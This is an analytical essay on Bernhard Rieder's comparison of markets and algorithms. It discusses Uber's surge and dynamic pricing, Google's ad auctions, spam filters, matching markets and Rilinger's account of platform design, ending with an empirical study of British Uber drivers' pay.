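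Rieder does not call this view "wrong", but he worries that prices are spreading into parts of life where people value things differently. His example is surge pricing. A doubled fare amounts to a claim that passengers in the area want more rides than drivers can provide. Uber's textbook defence is that higher fares bring more drivers onto the road. Critics have complained most about surges during emergencies, when the higher fare looks like profiteering. They could accept that rides are scarce and still object, because a fare that correctly signals a shortage also gives the rides to those who can pay, so a richer person going home can get one ahead of a nurse going to a hospital.

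Evgeny Morozov points out in New Left Review's *The Calculation Debate in the Age of Big Data* (2019) that under the older taxi system, the law obliged cab owners to offer everyone the same service at the same rate, whatever a driver knew about demand that evening. Morozov sees this as a form of solidarity that passengers lost when fares began to respond to data, though to a start-up it looked like a shortage of information.

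### Are these prices Hayek's prices?

Platform companies have made claims that sound much like Hayek's. Travis Kalanick, Uber's former chief executive, said, "We are not setting the price. The market is setting the price." Google's Omid Kordestani said in 2008 that advertisers determine the price of search advertisements through a competitive auction. In *On the wisdom of algorithmic markets*, Pip Thornton and John Danaher compare such claims with Hayek's argument and conclude that these marketplaces are closer to the central planning he attacked, though not identical to it. They do not cite Rieder's essay.

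Google held an auction each time someone searched for a keyword, and the winner paid one cent more per click than the next-highest bid. But Google scored the quality of each advertisement, so a high bidder with a low score might not appear. It excluded some content altogether. It gave charities free advertising worth up to $10,000 a month but capped their bids at $2. Before the British election of 2017, political parties began bidding on "dementia tax", the nickname for a proposal on social care, and an Alzheimer's charity fell from the top of the results to the second page.

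To examine Uber, Thornton and Danaher use an analysis of 54 million user sessions by Peter Cohen and colleagues, some of whom worked for the company. Surge pricing could raise fares but never lower them below the base rate, even when low demand justified a cut. The software also rounded its multipliers, so two passengers in nearly identical conditions could face different prices. Drivers did not set fares, so what they knew could affect prices only if they gamed the system. Because investors were covering Uber's losses, the company could charge fares that did not reflect the cost of a ride.

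The objection is stronger against Uber than against Google. Every market has rules, and a fishmonger who has to throw out rotten stock is still selling in a market. Google's advertisers choose their own bids, so a florist who bids more before Mother's Day puts her private knowledge into the price. An Uber driver who knows that a concert is about to end can drive to the hall, but he can't charge more. He also can't charge less when he is waiting for riders on a slow afternoon.

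Thornton and Danaher doubt that better software would solve the problem. Much of the knowledge Hayek had in mind is tacit, meaning that people act on it without being able to put it into words, whereas an algorithm needs data in a form its designers foresaw. This argument is too quick, because prices in an ordinary market don't contain tacit knowledge either. They respond to how people act on it, and software can too. When experienced drivers gather outside the concert hall, the company can learn from their movements something they may never have explained to anyone. But the software still records only the actions its designers allowed for, which don't include naming a price.

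All this counts heavily against Kalanick's statement, but it does little to weaken Rieder's main claim, which is about how people *justify* these systems. Kalanick's remark is the kind of naturalizing narrative that Rieder describes. Thornton and Danaher say they are attacking the rhetoric and not necessarily the reality, and they suspect that companies use the rhetoric to avoid responsibility for what happens in their marketplaces. The criticism does apply to one sentence in which Rieder presents Uber's dynamic pricing as an example of the price mechanism spreading to more of life. He accepts part of the company's story there, because Uber calculates the fare and so is spreading its own estimate of a market price.

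### Coordination without prices

Morozov thinks many readers of Hayek misunderstand what prices do. Strictly speaking, prices do not carry knowledge from one end of a market to the other, since a tin user never learns about the mine. He compares a price to an aerial snapshot of a battle, which makes sense only to someone who knows that both sides are trying to win. Prices work because everyone already understands that businesses seek profit and cut costs.

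Capitalist societies have a second channel, which carries news, advertising and reputation before anyone buys anything. Hayek knew this, and described competition as largely a contest for reputation or goodwill. Morozov sees digital ratings as a formal version of this channel. PageRank could be another, and may resemble reputation more than price, because a link shows others what somebody thinks of a page and nobody has to give anything up to make one.

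Morozov argues that if digital feedback can do some of what prices do, it could also coordinate people outside markets. He sketches three ways to do this. People could report social problems, and software could match them with others who have the skills to help, much as hackathons once brought charities and volunteer programmers together. Public institutions could use live information to adapt to local conditions, as the British cybernetician Stafford Beer proposed when he worked for Salvador Allende's government in Chile. The third and most detailed is the American economist Daniel Saros's plan for a whole economy.

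In Saros's plan, worker-run enterprises list their products in a General Catalogue, something between Amazon and Google. Before each production cycle, consumers rank what they want and say how much they will need. The enterprises use these requests to decide what to make and which materials to order. Consumers receive a basic income, with bonuses for keeping to their forecasts and for buying less than average. Prices still exist, but mainly to clear stock before the next cycle, and nobody's pay depends on sales.

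The bonuses show how hard it is to do without prices. People pay nothing to ask for things, so Saros has to reward them for asking honestly, and the reward partly replaces a price. Hayek would also have objected that the plan relies on people knowing their needs in advance, because he saw the economic problem as one of adapting to change. Morozov replies that companies can now use data to predict what customers want, and mentions Amazon's patent for shipping goods before anyone orders them. But Amazon learns from people spending their own money at posted prices, and its predictions might be worse without that.

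In his sketch of a plan, Saros trusts a procedure to combine millions of separate signals, as the neoliberals did, but he wants it to serve socialism. The trust in procedure that Rieder finds in both economics and computing therefore does not commit anyone to markets. Morozov thinks the larger obstacle to the plan is ownership, because a handful of technology companies control the infrastructure that collects the feedback.

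## Why does the design of a market or an algorithm become a political question?

Daniel Saros's planned economy and Google's advertising auction both reduce millions of separate signals to decisions, but their designers have very different goals. Rieder's third probe is about this freedom to build the same kind of machinery for different ends. He starts from the appendix to Gilles Deleuze's *Foucault* (1986, though Rieder's essay gives 1984), where Deleuze asks what might follow the periods into which Foucault divided European thought.

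### Three ideas of order

As Rieder reads Deleuze, classical naturalists, who arranged living things in tables, took order to be given in advance, while modern scholars saw it as something that forces produce over time. Darwin's tree of life begins with a single organism, and nobody could have predicted its branches, because each depended on how living things fared in their surroundings. The market, as liberal economists understand it, is also an order produced in this way.

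Deleuze then describes a third situation, the fini-unlimited, in which a finite number of components can form a practically unlimited number of combinations. He has the genetic code and the computer in mind. DNA has only four bases, but a stretch of ten can take just over a million forms (4¹⁰), and a stretch of twenty can take more than a trillion.

The usual English translation of Deleuze's *fini-illimité* is "unlimited finity". Rieder grants that this may be more elegant than "fini-unlimited" but thinks it drastically changes the emphasis. He doesn't say how. Perhaps it is because "unlimited finity" sounds like a kind of finitude, while Deleuze introduces the term by setting aside both infinity and finitude. "Fini-unlimited" gives equal weight to the limited stock of parts and the unlimited number of things they can make.

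### Databases and spam filters

Rieder argues that in computing, how data is arranged depends on what somebody wants to know. His main example is Edgar Codd's relational database of 1970, which was designed to split data into the smallest possible pieces and let people recombine them with a query language. Suppose a taxi company keeps one table of drivers, one of trips and one of ratings. A manager can list the drivers with the worst ratings, a planner can list the districts where passengers wait longest, and a driver could, if the company let her, list the hours that paid best. All three lists are accurate, and none is the single correct way to order the data. But people can only sort by what the company has recorded, and the company decides who may query the tables.

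The user of a spam filter marks some messages as spam, and the software judges later ones by their words, without needing a query. Rieder's *Engines of Order* (2020), which reuses passages of the essay, traces this technique, the Bayes classifier, to M. E. Maron's 1961 work on sorting scientific abstracts by subject. People assigned some of his 405 abstracts to categories, and a program worked out which words were typical of each category and used them to classify the rest.

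Take two people, with invented figures, and suppose that half of each person's mail is spam.

| | "Offer" appears in this share of spam | "Offer" appears in this share of wanted mail | Chance that a message with "offer" is spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| First user | 80% | 10% | 0.80 ÷ (0.80 + 0.10) = 0.89 |
| Second user, who collects discount codes | 20% | 60% | 0.20 ÷ (0.20 + 0.60) = 0.25 |

This short formula works only because the two kinds of mail are equally common. If a fifth of the first user's mail were spam, her 0.89 would drop to 0.67.

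A real filter weighs many words at once. For the first user, "offer" is eight times as common in spam as in wanted mail. If "interview" appears in 2% of her spam and 20% of her wanted mail, it is ten times as common in wanted mail. A message with both words then has odds of 8 to 10 of being spam, or a 44% chance. Programmers call the method "naive" because it wrongly treats words as independent, but it works surprisingly well.

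Two filters can classify the same message differently without either classification being wrong. Rieder calls this an "interested" reading of reality: "we know based on the decision we want to make," so the purpose comes first and determines what each word means.

That is fairly harmless with spam, since the person who defines spam also reads the mail. Rieder also discusses a payday lender that uses Facebook data to decide who is likely to repay. The lender needs no theory of why people default, because it can use earlier borrowers' repayment records to count every item on a new applicant's profile for or against her. The arithmetic could be the same as in the spam filter, but here the lender defines the desired outcome and the applicant bears the consequences. Rieder thinks values enter such a system mainly through the choice of that outcome.

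Companies can reply that users choose the outcome themselves by what they click on. Rieder connects this defence with "revealed preference", the economist Paul Samuelson's idea that what people buy shows what they want. If a music service recommends a song and someone plays it, the company gains traffic and can say that it satisfied the listener's preference, so it will rarely fail by this standard.

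In the 2017 essay, Rieder pointed out that Facebook's news feed need not maximise advertising revenue, and suggested that it could include the element of serendipity that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein had called for. His argument gained some support the following year, when Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would aim for "time well spent", even if people then spent less time on the site. Zuckerberg later described panels of users who ranked posts by how "meaningful" they found them. But Facebook itself chose the new aim and decided how to measure it. Rieder notes in the book that Zuckerberg also expected the change to be good for business in the long run.

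### Markets that people design

Economists reached a similar view of markets on their own. Market design, the field for which Alvin Roth and Lloyd Shapley won the Nobel Memorial Prize in 2012, treats the rules of each market as something to engineer. Even the neoliberals, who thought markets needed a lot of upkeep, had treated the market as a single mechanism. Rieder mentions Roth and Shapley only in a footnote, but a small example in the style of their work makes his point better than his own comparison of the job market with the stock market.

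Two doctors, Ana and Ben, are seeking posts at two hospitals, City and County. Ana prefers City and Ben prefers County, but City prefers Ben and County prefers Ana. If the doctors apply and each hospital takes the best applicant it gets, Ana goes to City and Ben to County, so both doctors get their first choice and both hospitals their second. If the hospitals make the offers instead, Ben goes to City and Ana to County, so the hospitals get their first choice and the doctors their second. Both results are stable, because no doctor and hospital would both prefer each other to their current matches. Supply, demand and preferences are the same in both cases, so the outcome depends only on which side proposes.

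If rules can matter so much, markets are neither natural nor all alike, and Rieder concludes that choosing their rules is an ethical and political question. He extends this argument to online rankings and filters. He thinks asking what a fair algorithm would look like in a specific context is more productive than debating whether algorithms are "objective."

Rieder does not say what fairness would require, and surge pricing shows why that is hard to define. He cites Utpal Dholakia's proposals in the *Harvard Business Review* to cap the surge multiplier and smooth out its fluctuations. With a cap, a passenger caught in a storm pays less. But if higher fares attract drivers, fewer will come, and the rides will go to whoever is quickest or luckiest with the app. Rieder also mentions that Uber had begun to suspend surge pricing in certain situations. His source is a news story about the New York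 immigration protests of January 2017, when Uber switched off surge pricing at an airport around the time of a taxi drivers' strike. Critics accused it of strikebreaking, though many of them would presumably have objected to a surge too.

### Does the argument need Deleuze?

A mechanism can follow different rules, and different rules leave different people better off. If no technical fact settles which rules to use, somebody has to choose, and the people affected can reasonably ask for reasons. The example of the two hospitals shows this, so most of the argument doesn't need a theory of historical periods.

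A choice becomes political when it binds people who disagree about it and can't easily go elsewhere. The number of possible combinations isn't what makes it political, since two possible rules can be enough, and chess allows a practically unlimited number of games without raising a political question. Deleuze's definition also doesn't require anyone to choose, since genes recombine without a purpose. Rieder adds the purpose himself, drawing on databases and filters.

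Deleuze is more useful for explaining why people overlook the choice. Someone who believes that order is given in advance, or that it emerges by itself, will treat a price or a ranking as something to discover and see little reason to argue with it. The historical claim that a new period has begun is harder to defend, and Rieder handles it cautiously. In *Engines of Order*, he repeats the passage on the fini-unlimited but says he does not mean to postulate a new épistémè. He thinks ideas of order do not exist apart from the techniques for ordering things, so he studies the techniques first.

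### Who chooses the rules?

Rieder hardly discusses who gets to design markets, a question the sociologist Georg Rilinger takes up. In *Algorithmic Management and the Social Order of Digital Markets* (2024), Rilinger argues that platform designers treat a market as a search algorithm, a procedure for finding the best match between buyers and sellers within constraints. Software carries out part of the procedure, and people carry out the rest by supplying information.

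On this account, the likeness Rieder noticed between markets and algorithms has become a working method. Rilinger traces this method to Hayek's argument, later turned against him, that no planner could work out what a market works out through prices. Economists later built formal models of the ideal market, found that real markets fell short, and tried to correct the institutions. Once they had computers, they noticed that even ideal trading between pairs of people cannot solve some problems, such as how to sell licences to use parts of the radio spectrum. A licence may be worth far more to a company that also holds the neighbouring one, so the seller has to compare whole bundles of licences, and software does this better than bargaining.

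Rilinger uses the idea to explain why some platforms control their users so much more tightly than others.

| Platform | What users can decide | How closely the organisation polices them | Rilinger's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Craigslist (classified advertisements) | Almost everything | Hardly at all | Local, slow trades that people can arrange themselves |
| Etsy (crafts) | A great deal | Closely | Goods too varied for standard forms, and sellers who compete |
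| Feeding America (donated food) | Only their bids | Hardly at all | Simple inputs and a shared goal |
| Uber | A few fixed choices | Closely | Fast, complex matching, and drivers whose interests differ from the company's |

The table shows how a company's goal narrows Rieder's "practically unlimited" range of designs. A company that has decided to find the cheapest driver for every passenger within seconds can't let drivers and passengers haggle, but the company chose that goal. Rilinger adds that what counts as "optimal" depends partly on power, because a platform can favour one side heavily if the other has nowhere better to go. Small groups of experts inside private firms build these systems, and the firms largely decide whether to listen to users. Feeding America, a charity that distributes donations among 210 regional food banks, gives its bidders more of a say. A food bank that feels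 unfairly treated can ask an independent panel to review the auction's rules.

Uber's drivers have had to improvise. Some gathered at places such as airports and switched off their apps together until the apparent shortage triggered surge pricing, then came back online to collect the higher fares. Uber responded with closer tracking and penalties.

Rilinger describes what designers would do if they followed the theory of market design, and he did not study them at work. He acknowledges that office politics, rivalries between experts and designers' own tastes also shape what a company builds. His account therefore explains why Uber and Craigslist differ better than it explains why Uber made any particular change.

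### What happened when Uber changed its pricing

Until 2023, Uber kept a fixed share of each fare in Britain, first 20 and later 25 per cent. Under what it calls dynamic pricing, it now sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip, using factors that it only partly discloses. Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, examined the effects with Worker Info Exchange, an organisation that helps gig workers obtain their data. They used data protection law to get the records of 258 British drivers, covering more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024.

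Even with the records, Binns and colleagues could not simply look up Uber's share of each fare. The files had no trip number linking fares to payments, so they had to match the tables by timestamp. A driver without the tables or the key that joins them can make little use of Codd's freedom to recombine data.

| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Uber's median share of the fare | 25% | 29% |
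| Average hourly pay, counting waiting time, adjusted for inflation | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Average hourly pay, leaving out waiting time, adjusted for inflation | £37.01 | £35.91 |

The pay figures compare the year before the change with the year after it, and they do not deduct fuel, insurance or repairs. Among the 114 drivers with records throughout those two years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more.

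Uber says its share of fares has stayed stable, and the mean did stay at 25 per cent. The median can still be higher. If Uber took 2, 29, 29, 30 and 35 per cent of the fares on five trips, the mean would be 25 per cent and the median 29. In the real data, Uber took more than half of some fares and lost money on others. It tended to take a larger share of expensive trips, on which drivers also earned less per minute.

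When Uber took a fixed 25 per cent of each fare, drivers and the company had a common interest in higher fares. If a fare rose from £20 to £30, the driver's pay rose from £15 to £22.50. Now the fare can rise without the driver getting any of the increase. One driver told Binns and colleagues about a passenger who had paid £64 for a trip that earned him £32. He knew the fare only because he had asked her, and Uber has since banned drivers from asking.

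The two rows on hourly pay show that measurement also involves a choice. An employment tribunal counted the time drivers spend waiting for a request as work, while Uber pays only for the drive to the passenger and the trip. Uber's measure misses most of the fall in pay because much of it came from longer waits. Extra drivers on standby cost the company very little, so it has little reason to prefer the tribunal's measure.

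The evidence is strongest on Uber's share of fares, which varies from trip to trip because Uber designed the system that way. The fall in pay is harder to interpret because passenger demand, traffic and the number of drivers were also changing, and Binns and colleagues do not claim to isolate its cause. The drivers they studied had volunteered through a group that campaigns for drivers, so they may have had more trouble with the company than most of Britain's roughly 100,000 Uber drivers.

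Binns and colleagues' finding that pay became unpredictable is weaker still. They trained statistical models on one year's trips and tested them on another's, where a score of 1 meant perfect prediction and 0 meant doing no better than guessing the average. A model trained on 2022 failed completely on 2023, which they take as a sign that what drivers had learned about good times and places had lost its value. But a model trained on 2017 scored 0.79 on 2023 and 0.83 on 2024. Something besides the new pricing may have caused the failure, perhaps the change Uber made to its records in early 2022.

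Surge pricing, Rieder's own example, followed a rule that Uber defended in public. Drivers cannot see the rule behind the 2023 system, so that system is not quite a test of his example. Uber's chief executive told investors that the aim was "the right trip at the right price to the right driver", which doesn't specify what makes a price right, or for whom.

Some of the drivers in the research wanted Uber to advise them when to work, so that fewer would sit waiting at the same time. Binns and colleagues think demand is predictable enough for a company with Uber's data to offer shifts at set hours. None of the drivers had been able to bargain over the new pricing, and one said they had agreed to it because they had no other option. Legislators in Colorado have taken one design decision away from the platforms by requiring them by law to show drivers the fare, distance and direction of a ride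 before they accept it.
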